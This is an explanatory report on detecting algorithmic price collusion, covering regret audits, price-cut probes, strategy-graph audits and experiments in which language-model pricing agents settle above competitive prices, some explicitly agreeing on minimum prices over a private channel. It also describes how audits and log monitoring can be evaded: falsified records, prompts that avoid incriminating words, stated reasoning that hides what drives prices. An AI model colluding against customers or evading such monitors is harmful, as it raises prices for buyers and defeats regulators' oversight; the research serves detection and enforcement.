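| Mean-based, with no best-fixed-price regret | The same type of algorithm | Competitive prices when the cheaper seller serves the whole market |
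| Mean-based, with no best-fixed-price regret | A manipulator that also has no best-fixed-price regret | Prices above the competitive level in a constant share of rounds |
| No calibrated regret | No calibrated regret | A correlated equilibrium, which the audit treats as competitive |

The manipulator in the fourth row comes from the 2025 refinement, which proves the result for a specially constructed market where customers see the two products as different. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both would eventually pass an audit of best-fixed-price regret. This example supports calibrated regret more strongly than the earlier one because neither seller has private information.

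An audit of calibrated regret would flag the optimiser. It would have earned nearly 1 instead of 0.37 by charging slightly less than the learner in every round, so its regret is about 0.63. Hartline (2026) argues in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* that the outcome isn't collusion, because one seller is competing and collusion requires at least two colluding sellers. In his view, any reasonable definition must leave each seller a way to avoid colluding.

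This reply defends the definition, but customers still pay high prices even though the agent has been cleared. They are protected only if the audit covers both sellers, but one of them may be a person or a simple price list. According to Quanta Magazine, Hartline acknowledges that his preferred rule, which would allow only algorithms without swap regret, would not prevent every bad outcome when those algorithms compete with people.

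### False records, unknown costs and clumsy sellers

A dishonest seller could pass by falsifying only the few records in which its agent tried a lower price. In the 1% example, understating sales at 1.662 by 18% makes that price look no more profitable than 1.925. An incorrect recorded probability can have the same effect. If the records give a 1% chance of charging 1.662 but the true chance is 0.8%, the estimated profit at that price drops from 0.412 to 0.329, and the regret disappears.

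Hartline, Long and Zhang reply that modern cryptography would let a seller prove that it drew each price from the recorded distribution. Such a proof would deal with false probabilities but not with false sales figures, which an auditor would have to check against a marketplace's or payment company's records. The margin of error and the pessimistic assumptions are meant to keep honest errors in estimated sales from helping a seller pass, but they also cause more sellers that price competitively to fail.

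A coordinating seller can also pass an audit if the auditor is uncertain about its costs. At a unit cost of 1.53, a price of 1.925 would be competitive in the two-seller market, so an auditor who considers that cost plausible will find no regret. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning agents usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the agent would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.3 plausible.

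Hartline and colleagues respond that a regulator should investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, and that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. These measures would help, but both versions of the audit also assume that a seller's cost stays the same throughout. That assumption fits petrol retailing poorly, because wholesale prices change constantly.

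An honest agent that prices badly can also fail. Suppose one seller charges 1.30 to attract customers while its rival charges 1.473. The first seller earns 0.192 when it could have earned 0.223, so its regret is about 0.031, three times that of the pair coordinating at 1.646. Any threshold strict enough to fail the pair would also fail the discounter. Xu and colleagues add that noisy honest markets also show calibrated regret, so a threshold lenient enough to pass them can also pass coordinated bidders.

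Roth told Quanta Magazine that an agent can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which he said has not historically been illegal. The 2025 paper argues in response that firms use pricing software to make money and can easily obtain algorithms that optimise, so a firm has no good business reason to use one that doesn't. This argument is reasonable for a large retailer but less convincing for a small shop with a fixed markup, or a new seller that accepts low profits while it builds a customer base.

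An auditor can at least avoid flagging the discounter by checking whether higher or lower prices would have earned it more. The discounter would have earned more by charging more, whereas coordinating agents would have earned more by charging less. This check doesn't help a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell such a seller from one manipulating the market, and concludes that competitive prices require rules against both.

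## What can be learned by changing a price and watching the response?

In a probe, someone deliberately changes one seller's price at a random moment and records what the other sellers do next. This can show whether an agent kept its price high because a cut would have started a price war, which a regret audit cannot show because it takes rivals' prices as given. The evidence on probes comes from simulations, where researchers can override an agent at will.

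### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning agents settle on their prices, then overrode one agent's price for a single period. The most common shared price was 1.78. When the researchers cut one agent's price from 1.78 to 1.58, the other agent charged about 1.54 in the next period. The overridden agent, free to choose again, charged slightly less than 1.58. Both prices then climbed back gradually, usually within five to seven periods.

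The temporary price war made the cut unprofitable. More than 95% of forced cuts lowered the overridden agent's total discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4%. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss equals 60 to 80% of one period's profit. An agent that has learned this has a reason not to cut its price, which is why the pattern looks like punishment.

Calvano and colleagues used smaller price cuts to argue against another possibility, that the agents have learned one resting point and drift back to it after any disturbance. When they lowered one agent's price from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents dropped their prices to around 1.55 in the next period. If the agents were simply returning to a resting point, prices would have moved back up.

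Small cuts also make it easier to rule out ordinary competition. In the two-seller market, the most profitable one-period reply to a larger cut, to 1.58, is about 1.52, so a reply of 1.54 is no harsher than ordinary competition. The most profitable reply to a smaller cut, to 1.74, is about 1.59. An agent that drops to around 1.55 in response gives up some profit, which is closer to what Dorner would accept as evidence of coordination.

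The pattern itself replicates well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to cut its price in each of their 1,024 trained pairs, and the other lowered its price in 1,013 of them. The rival's price fell by 0.303 on average, from 1.775 to about 1.47, roughly the competitive price. In 1,006 pairs, both agents returned to their old prices or price cycle after an average of 4.7 periods.

### Does a price war show that punishment sustains the price?

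Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that average responses could hide many different zigzag patterns in individual runs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) largely answers this objection by finding the price war, with varying severity, in every run retained for analysis.

Den Boer and his co-authors also show that agents can produce the whole pattern without being in an equilibrium sustained by punishment. Suppose two sellers can charge only 1.925 or 1.473 and both normally charge 1.925. If seller 1 alone charged the low price last period, both charge it this period. Otherwise, both charge the high price.

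A researcher who forces seller 1 to cut its price will see a one-period price war, then a return to 1.925. The cut costs seller 1 money as long as its discount factor is above 0.27. But if seller 2 cuts its price, seller 1 does not respond. Seller 2 could undercut forever and earn 0.368 a period instead of 0.3375, so no threat is keeping its price up. A monitor could detect this difference between the sellers by forcing each to cut its price in turn.

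Forcing a single price cut also tests only one kind of deviation. In 1,023 of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's 1,024 pairs, at least one agent could have earned more by switching to another strategy against its partner. And a price war can be too mild to deter even a simple cut. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, about 20% of the runs in which the tested cut was profitable still showed a reward-and-punishment pattern, and more training did not strengthen the punishment.

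The most awkward finding is that aggressive price wars also followed price rises, even though a seller should welcome the extra customers when a rival becomes more expensive. Epivent and Lambin (2024) report this in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. Some of their agents even settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from those. They accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but it doesn't much resemble a cartel punishing a member for cheating.

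In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) got a similar result when they averaged 80 simulated runs. Their agents behaved like those of Calvano and colleagues after one was forced to cut its price, but when one was forced to raise its price, the other lowered its own. The researchers conclude that the agents seem simply to have learned to return to their old price, and have a limited understanding of the market.

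A plain return does not easily explain the overshooting after small cuts. Perhaps the agents have instead learned one familiar situation and charge low prices in most others. Calvano and colleagues' figures fit this reading, since agents that had settled at 1.78 cut their price by about 13% whether their rival had dropped to 1.43 or to 1.74. Such a habit can still make undercutting unprofitable, even if it did not develop as a response to undercutting.

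### Designing a live probe

Outside a simulation, a rival's price may fall after a probe because its costs happened to fall. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a simple rule in its simulations: one agent has to charge the competitive price, and any price cut by the other within five periods counts as a sign of cooperation. In a live market this rule would also count coincidences and ordinary competitive replies. A live probe therefore needs control periods and random timing:

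1. The monitor lists suitable time slots, far enough apart for one price war to end before the next slot begins.
2. It randomly assigns half of the slots to the probe and half to the control.
3. In a probe slot, the chosen seller's price drops by a small fixed amount for one period. In a control slot, the seller's agent prices as usual.
4. In both kinds of slot, the monitor compares the rival's average price over the next five periods with its price just before the slot.
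5. The response is the difference between the two averages, probe minus control.

Unlike the dependence tests, random assignment lets the monitor account for cost changes, holidays and shared suppliers without measuring them, because they affect both groups of slots equally on average.

The number of slots depends on the size of the response. If d is the response divided by the standard deviation of the rival's ordinary price movements, a test at the 5% level with 80% power needs:

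observations in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

A response of half a standard deviation takes about 63 observations in each group. The table assumes one slot every 20 periods.

| Response, in standard deviations | Observations in each group | Time needed if sellers reprice every ten minutes | Time needed if sellers reprice daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 4 days | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 | 63 | 18 days | 7 years |
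| 0.2 | 393 | 109 days | 43 years |

Probing is quick where software reprices constantly and hopeless where it reprices once a day, unless the monitor can pool many similar markets.

Competitive sellers also respond to a rival's price cut, so a response alone doesn't show coordination. Suppose both sellers charge 1.66 and the probe lowers one price to 1.58. If 1.66 is the competitive price because costs are higher than they look, the rival's most profitable reply is to cut its price by about 0.03. Calvano and colleagues' agents that had settled at 1.66 cut theirs by about 0.13. If the rival's price ordinarily had a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference of 0.10 between the two responses would be half a standard deviation.

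The exact competitive reply to a price cut depends on demand, but the monitor can use a rough upper limit. With logit demand and two similar sellers, the most profitable reply to a small cut is always less than half the size of the cut, whatever the sellers' costs. A seller that automatically matches price cuts lowers its price by exactly the size of the cut. A rival that lowers its price by more than the cut warrants further investigation.

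A monitor could also add a third group of slots in which the price rises. A competitive seller has reason to raise its own price by part of that amount, so a rival that cuts its price instead is not competing in any ordinary sense. Epivent and Lambin's finding weakens the case that these agents punish as cartels do, but it gives the monitor another sign to look for.

| Type of rival | After a small temporary cut | After a small temporary rise |
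|---|---|---|
| Competitive seller that watches prices | A smaller cut | A smaller rise |
| Rule that matches price cuts | An equal cut | No change |
| Q-learning agents in the simulations | Often a larger cut, then a gradual recovery | Often also a cut |
| Agent that never sees its rival's price | No prompt change | No prompt change |

The response should still be visible when demand changes. In a market with booms and slumps, Ye forced one of two agents to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount. Both then switched to low prices, whether demand was high or low, before returning to their usual pattern.

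### Who pays, and do agents adapt?

In a competitive market, a probe costs the seller whose price is changed little, because its profit barely changes near its best price. Cutting the price by 0.08 from 1.473 for one period costs that seller about 3% of the period's profit. Its rival loses about 15% if it doesn't respond, although it may have done nothing wrong and never agreed to take part. Over 63 probes, the rival would lose between nine and ten periods' profit.

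In a coordinated market, the chosen seller also loses profit in the price wars. If each probe costs it 0.6 to 0.8 of a period's profit, 63 probes would cost it 38 to 50 periods' profit. That is six to eight hours of profit for a seller that reprices every ten minutes and five to seven weeks for one that reprices daily. A marketplace could cover part of this by funding a temporary discount, so that rivals see a lower price while the seller still receives its usual one. Forced price rises are harder to justify because customers pay for them.

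Agents that are still learning will learn from the probes. Random timing stops them from predicting a probe, but they could learn to ignore any cut that lasts one period and still punish longer ones, so the monitor can vary the length of the cuts. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they held the forced cut for five periods. Frequent probes might also weaken the coordination the monitor is trying to measure, since persistent randomness can push learning agents towards competition.

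More capable agents may respond differently. When Grondin and colleagues held one seller's price permanently just above the competitive level, the ordinary Q-learning agent cut its price too little and lost most of its customers. They then tested an agent that used a neural network instead of a table and learned from both old and recent data, giving recent data more weight when its profits fell. It cut its price immediately, as a competitive seller would. Probe results from simple Q-learning agents may therefore be a poor guide to how newer software responds.

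A probe can also fail because the monitor watches only the rival of the seller whose price was changed. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained pairs of agents that could see only their own last price. Their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rival did not react, but the agent itself made a further cut before returning to the old price.

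After charging a low price, the agent usually charges an even lower one, which Courthoud calls self-punishment. Every trial cut therefore seems to the agent to lead to poor profits. To discover that a steady, moderate undercut is profitable, it would have to experiment twice in a row, which almost never happens late in training. A monitor should therefore track the probed seller as well as its rivals.

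### Retraining one agent

Courthoud proposes a test based on the idea that an agent that can learn a collusive strategy should also be able to learn to exploit one. The tester freezes one agent's policy, resets the other agent's exploration to the maximum and lets it learn again from scratch. If the retrained agent finds a more profitable strategy, the tester treats this as a sign of collusion.

In Courthoud's simulations, the retrained agent earned more, both when agents could see their rivals' prices and when they couldn't. In a placebo case, where the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining did not produce a better strategy.

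The placebo is an easy case, however. Real competitors make mistakes, and a retrained agent could learn to exploit a rival that merely prices badly, so the test could wrongly flag that rival. The test could also miss coordination between two agents whose strategies are best replies to each other, because retraining would find no improvement. A regret audit would still catch such a pair. Calvano and colleagues thought their trained agents left very little room for exploitation, which is hard to reconcile with Courthoud's result.

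Courthoud concedes that forced retraining is impractical. Firms would lose money while their agents relearned, and every rival would have to stop learning in the meantime. A more practical version uses the agent's own past experiments. For each situation and price, the tester finds the last time the agent tried that price in that situation, and notes the profit and the situation that followed. The tester then works out the best strategy from these records and compares it with the agent's own. This method needs data from only one firm and doesn't interfere with the market.

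The results are noisier. When agents could see each other's prices, the recalculated strategy consistently set more competitive prices, but its profits were not significantly higher, which Courthoud attributes to overfitting. When agents saw only their own prices, profits seemed to rise but varied a lot. The placebo again showed no improvement. An online summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* calls the test "extremely successful" in a controlled setting, which overstates the results, given those profits.

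The records also become outdated. Once an agent has mostly stopped experimenting, its latest record for an unusual combination of situation and price may date from when its rival behaved quite differently.

### Mapping every response of a frozen policy

If an authority can obtain a frozen policy from each seller, it can test what each would charge in every situation without touching the live market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn, in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, turn the results into a graph. Each point is a possible pair of last prices, and one arrow leads from it to the pair that the two policies would charge next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a pair of prices that no longer changes or to a repeating cycle.

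The simplest version has three prices (competitive, monopoly and halfway between), which gives nine possible pairs of prices. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine pairs lead directly to the pair of competitive prices. In one fully collusive equilibrium, the monopoly pair leads to itself and the competitive pair leads to the monopoly pair. The other seven pairs lead first to the competitive pair and then to the monopoly pair.

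To calculate the bottleneck score, the auditor takes each point outside the resting point or cycle and counts how many points pass through it on their route there, including the point itself. The highest count is the score, which graph theorists call maximum betweenness. It is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one. The auditor can also count the points that lead directly to the resting prices. There are nine in the competitive example and two in the collusive one.

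The three-price game has exactly 101 equilibria across all discount factors, and all of them are known, so Eschenbaum and Meylahn could check these measures against the complete set. The table gives the average for each type.

| Measure | Competitive (28 equilibria) | Partly collusive (48) | Fully collusive (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck score, out of 8 | 1.00 | 5.33 | 7.52 |
| Points leading directly to the resting prices | 6.75 | 4.33 | 2.48 |
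| Average steps to the resting prices | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.96 |

No competitive equilibrium had a bottleneck score above 1, and no fully collusive one scored below 5.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the collusion index had a correlation of +0.67 with the bottleneck score, −0.67 with the number of direct routes and +0.57 with the average number of steps. Differences in discount factor don't fully explain the correlation with the bottleneck score, which was +0.73 among the pairs with a discount factor of 0.95. Among those pairs, the ones with a collusion index above 0.8 had a median bottleneck score of 223 out of a possible 224.

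A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn offer no cutoff that works across markets, and they describe the method as a screen. Its main advantage is that it needs only the pattern of arrows, with no information about costs, demand or even the prices themselves. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the resting price is high. A bottleneck could come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response to a situation the agent rarely met in training.

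### Pairing agents with strangers

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also matched 500 pairs of policies from different training runs with each other. The average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14, much as it had when Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new rivals.

If an authority held frozen pricing policies from several markets with similar costs and demand, it could pair policies from different markets and see whether profits collapsed. A collapse would suggest that the original partners had been coordinating, because a seller whose high price came only from loyal customers should do about as well against any sensible rival. The test would miss agents that had learned to coordinate with many kinds of partner.

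Rematching also exposed a weakness in the bottleneck score. The rematched pairs mostly priced competitively, but their average score was still 89 out of 224, and the score was almost uncorrelated with the index among them (+0.06). Their graphs still contained traces of punishment habits that no longer supported high prices. The number of direct routes was more strongly correlated with the index (−0.46). An authority that relied on the bottleneck score alone could flag a harmless pair.

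### Where the maps fall short

The graph measures miss collusion sustained by permanent punishment. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them cuts its price, then compete forever. The monopoly price pair is then isolated on the graph, and nearly all other pairs lead to competition. The auditor analyses the largest connected part of the graph, which looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive in the three-price game, 27 contain a hidden arrangement of this kind. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that learned policies rarely contain one, probably because constant experimentation during training would set off the permanent price war.

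An auditor who knows the competitive and monopoly prices could look for isolated high-price points directly. As Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe it, Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026) classifies each resting point by its price and by how many situations lead to it, and combines this with tests on the price history. Zhou also studies ways to remove the high-priced resting points. Looking for these points directly should be better at finding permanent punishment, but it gives up the advantage of needing no price benchmarks.

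The size of the map is a more practical obstacle. With m possible prices, n sellers and a memory of k past periods, there are m^(nk) situations. That is 225 for 15 prices, two sellers and a memory of one period, and about 11.4 million for three sellers and a memory of two periods. Grondin and colleagues give a figure of more than 10²³ for two sellers with a memory of ten periods. Real software probably compresses its inputs, which would shrink the map if the authority knew how the inputs were compressed. Sampling situations would also help, but could miss the few responses that reveal a bottleneck.

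The authority would also have to check that the frozen copy matches the policy the seller actually uses. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have not tested their measures on policies that randomise or keep learning, or in markets with more than two sellers. A language-model agent may give different prices for the same history, so each history could lead to several next prices with different probabilities, but the current measures assume exactly one.

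## Does an agent's stated reasoning show whether it is coordinating?

Developers often make a language-model agent explain its price and leave notes for the next period, partly because this improves its performance. In experiments, this text affects prices but does not reliably show whether sellers are coordinating.

### Two GPT-4 agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-seller market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices and its own results for up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written the period before. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could not communicate and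 were not told that their rival was software.

The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in a closing passage. The first included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second included encouragement to try risky or aggressive experiments and a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Over 21 runs per prompt, prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the second, prices averaged 1.69, and average profits give a collusion index of about 0.55. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits.

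The extra information in the second prompt doesn't explain the gap. When Fish and her co-authors asked agents with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, all 20 answers from each group were yes. A third prompt told agents that profit is better sooner than later, which ought to make undercutting more attractive. The average price barely changed, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as with the second prompt. A seller could therefore raise prices by adding a sentence that looks harmless to its lawyers, and even a specialist might not predict which sentence would have that effect.

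In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Average profits give an index of about 0.43, so GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level but earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

### Does the written plan affect the price?

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the first prompt, which had led to higher prices. To find out whether such sentences influence prices or merely accompany them, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation:

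1. They reset a finished run to the moment before one of its early periods.
2. They replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and erased its other notes.
3. They let the agent set a price and compared it with the price in the original run.

Over 3,024 trials, the implanted sentence raised the price by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Because the effects went in opposite directions, erasing the other notes can't explain both.

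The notes also act as the agent's memory. They return in its next prompt, so they can influence later prices, whereas an explanation written only for a reader might not. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 when the researchers erased them after every period.

The implantation results also suggest that agents' written reasoning leaves out some of what influences their prices. The price-war sentence raised prices by 0.058 among agents with the second prompt but by only 0.020 among those with the first. Fish and colleagues infer that the first prompt already disposed agents to avoid price wars, even though the agents seldom wrote about them. Finding one such sentence would be weak evidence of which prompt an agent had, raising a monitor's estimate for the first prompt only from about 50% to 60%.

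The researchers also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. With the first prompt, an agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average when a rival cut its price by 0.10. If the rival kept its price down, the estimates imply an eventual cut of about 0.02. The researchers consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment strategy. But the most profitable one-period reply in this market is a cut of about 0.04, so the measured response is weaker than ordinary competition would produce.

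### When sellers use different models

Real competitors may buy their agents from different suppliers or give them different goals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested such differences with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, in the same two-seller market. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80 on average. Three changes reduced this:

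- **Different patience.** When the researchers told one agent to care only about immediate profit, the average fell to 1.62.
- **Unequal data.** When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58.
- **Different algorithms.** An agent facing a trained Q-learner never settled. The lower of the two prices ended at about 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it had not.

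A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price. A large and a small version of the same model settled at 1.78, although they took more than twice as long. The larger one held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

Adding sellers beyond three lowered prices, but by less than the paper's percentages suggest. The average price with four sellers was 1.63. The paper's figure of 11% above the competitive level is based on the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33, so the average was about 23% above it. That was still only 42% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 73% for two sellers.

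*Who Leads and Who Collects* gives the fullest account of mixed markets. It put four sellers in the market, where the monopoly price is 2.05, and used the cheapest models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. It ran each of eleven mixes 20 times, with 200 periods per run. In markets with two models, two sellers used each model.

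| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |
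| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |

The index was sometimes low even when prices were high. Prices set by GPT-5 nano agents on their own usually drifted well above the monopoly price, where so many customers stopped buying that profits collapsed.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce coordination. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Which models were in a market seems to matter more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and both largely stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. GPT-5 nano never stopped adjusting, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the other 120. The effects of particular mixes are less certain,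 because none stayed significant after the study's main correction for testing seven mixes.

The seller that led prices up did not gain the most. DeepSeek earned more than Claude when they shared a market, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit advantage of about 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, the agent with the lower price also earned more.

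Gemini and Claude agents rarely retaliated. After period 30, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude agents did so 18% of the time. A monitor that ran a probe in one of these markets would usually see no response, even though prices were close to the monopoly level.

### Agents with and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

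When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. The matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the messages, because sellers with equal costs could match prices while competing. Anthropic also notes that agents in similar situations tend to act alike. In a separate programming experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch.

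If the agents had no private channel, there would be no private messages to document an agreement, and the only written evidence of intent would be what each agent wrote for itself.

### The same words for different conduct

The notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* show that a search for suspicious words could be badly misleading. The table gives the share of periods in which each model's notes contained a given term, across all the markets it took part in. The last column gives the collusion index when all four sellers used that model.

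| Model | "Price war" | "Collude" or "collusion" | "Cooperate" or "coordinate" | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.9% | 20.8% | 46.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 25.6% | 23.2% | 53.2% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 52.8% | 33.9% | 24.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.15 |

A search for "collusion" would rank DeepSeek as the most suspicious model, although half of its single-model markets settled near the competitive price. The DeepSeek agents described the price they settled on as tacit collusion whether it was high or close to competitive. GPT-5 nano's notes would raise almost no suspicion, yet its customers usually paid more than a monopolist would have charged. In four of the Gemini markets, the agents wrote about a stable, cooperative equilibrium while every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of competitive profit.

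The quotations in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* have the same ambiguity. One agent in a high-priced market said it charged 1.79 to avoid a price war. Another gave a similar reason for not undercutting in a five-seller market where prices never settled. A third wrote about fostering cooperation with a Q-learner that was undercutting it. A competitive seller can also have good reason to avoid a price war, so giving that reason does not show whether an agent is coordinating.

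An explanation may also leave out whatever produced the price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* treats its agents' notes as description only, and cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its action. Fish and colleagues also warn against taking such explanations at face value, citing 2025 papers by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues. The cited studies are about language models in general, but they give no reason to expect pricing agents to differ.

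Asking the agent directly is no more reliable. Fish and her co-authors asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. A merchant who received that answer could use the model in good faith and still end up charging supracompetitive prices.

Researchers might examine a model's internal computations instead of its stated reasoning. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that even the most advanced methods cannot fully explain how these models turn inputs into outputs. The paper's experiments used a model whose internals are open to inspection, but its analysis relied on prices and written text. The paper adds that enforcers cannot verify what human executives were thinking either, so they judge their conduct. This is a fair reason to measure prices, but high prices can also have innocent causes.

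### The case for keeping logs

Logs are useful even if the reasoning in them is unreliable, because they can preserve direct evidence such as messages between agents or a seller's instruction to follow a rival's price. PYMNTS, a payments news site, warns that agents bargaining with one another could reach cartel-like outcomes through private, unrecorded exchanges, leaving no trace for enforcers.

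With a complete log, an auditor can also run experiments. If a seller stores the full prompt, the notes carried over, the model version, the settings and the resulting price, an auditor can submit the same prompt many times and estimate how likely the agent was to charge each price. A regret audit requires those probabilities. The auditor can also change one sentence in the prompt and see whether the price changes, as in the implantation tests. Such tests can reveal an influence the agent never mentioned.

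Firms may have their own reasons to keep these records. Daniel Glad, an American antitrust official whom Fish and colleagues quote, told a 2026 conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

A seller that expects enforcers to read its logs may keep none, or tell its agent to avoid certain words. Even without such an instruction, GPT-5 nano's agents said almost nothing about coordination, and their prices were the highest in the study. An authority would therefore be unwise to clear a seller because its logs look innocent.

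### What updates and prompt changes do to a test

Suppose an authority uses the screen from the earlier examples, which has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. An update to the agents' model then shifts the screen's statistic by one standard deviation in every market, without changing whether anyone coordinates. If the statistic is normally distributed, an upward shift raises the false-positive rate to 26%. With 2% of markets coordinated, the share of alarms that are correct falls from about a quarter to 7%. A downward shift cuts the power to 44%.

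Differences between models can be much larger than this. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* repeated its main tests with GPT-5 mini, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, compared with 1.80 for the DeepSeek model. Two agents that cared only about immediate profit charged 1.05 with GPT-5 mini and 1.47 with the DeepSeek model. Markets settled in 19 of 20 runs with Claude Haiku but never with GPT-5 nano, so a screen for steady prices would have a similar problem if sellers switched from Haiku to nano.

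Changing the prompt can have just as large an effect, and a seller can do it without changing its software. An instruction to avoid collusion cut the price of the patient GPT-5 mini pair from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost, although each condition had only five runs. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in those markets, but outside enforcement did. GPT-5 mini was also one of the three models in that study, so the choice of model alone probably doesn't explain the different results. The instruction may therefore not work in every market, and a test calibrated on agents without it may not work on agents that have it.

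A provider can also change a model without the seller noticing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* collected its data in two batches, with identical settings, on consecutive days in September 2026. In the markets that mixed Gemini and GPT, the average index was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. The study could not rule out that a provider had changed a model overnight. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, because the probability that at least one of the eleven mixes would differ this much by luck is about 11%.

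A monitor could at least use logs of model versions and prompts to tell when to recalibrate its screen. After a change, it could run the new version in simulated markets with known costs, measure the screen's error rates again and discard the old threshold if they had changed. It can test a version only while the provider still offers it. A seller can keep a copy of a Q-learning table indefinitely, but a seller that rents access to a language model may be unable to reproduce last year's agent when an investigator asks for it.

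## Can added randomness stop agents from coordinating?

Tests, probes and logs all depend on working out whether agents are coordinating, which is difficult if the agents are opaque. Randomisation could help even when no one can tell. A regulator or marketplace adds randomness for every seller, either to the information agents receive, the prices they charge, or the times when they can change a price. The hope is that this makes it harder for coordinating agents to track one another, with little effect on agents that are competing. Random timing has produced the most encouraging results so far, but only in simulations, and mostly with agents that can't see a rival's current price.

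### How long can a price cut stay hidden?

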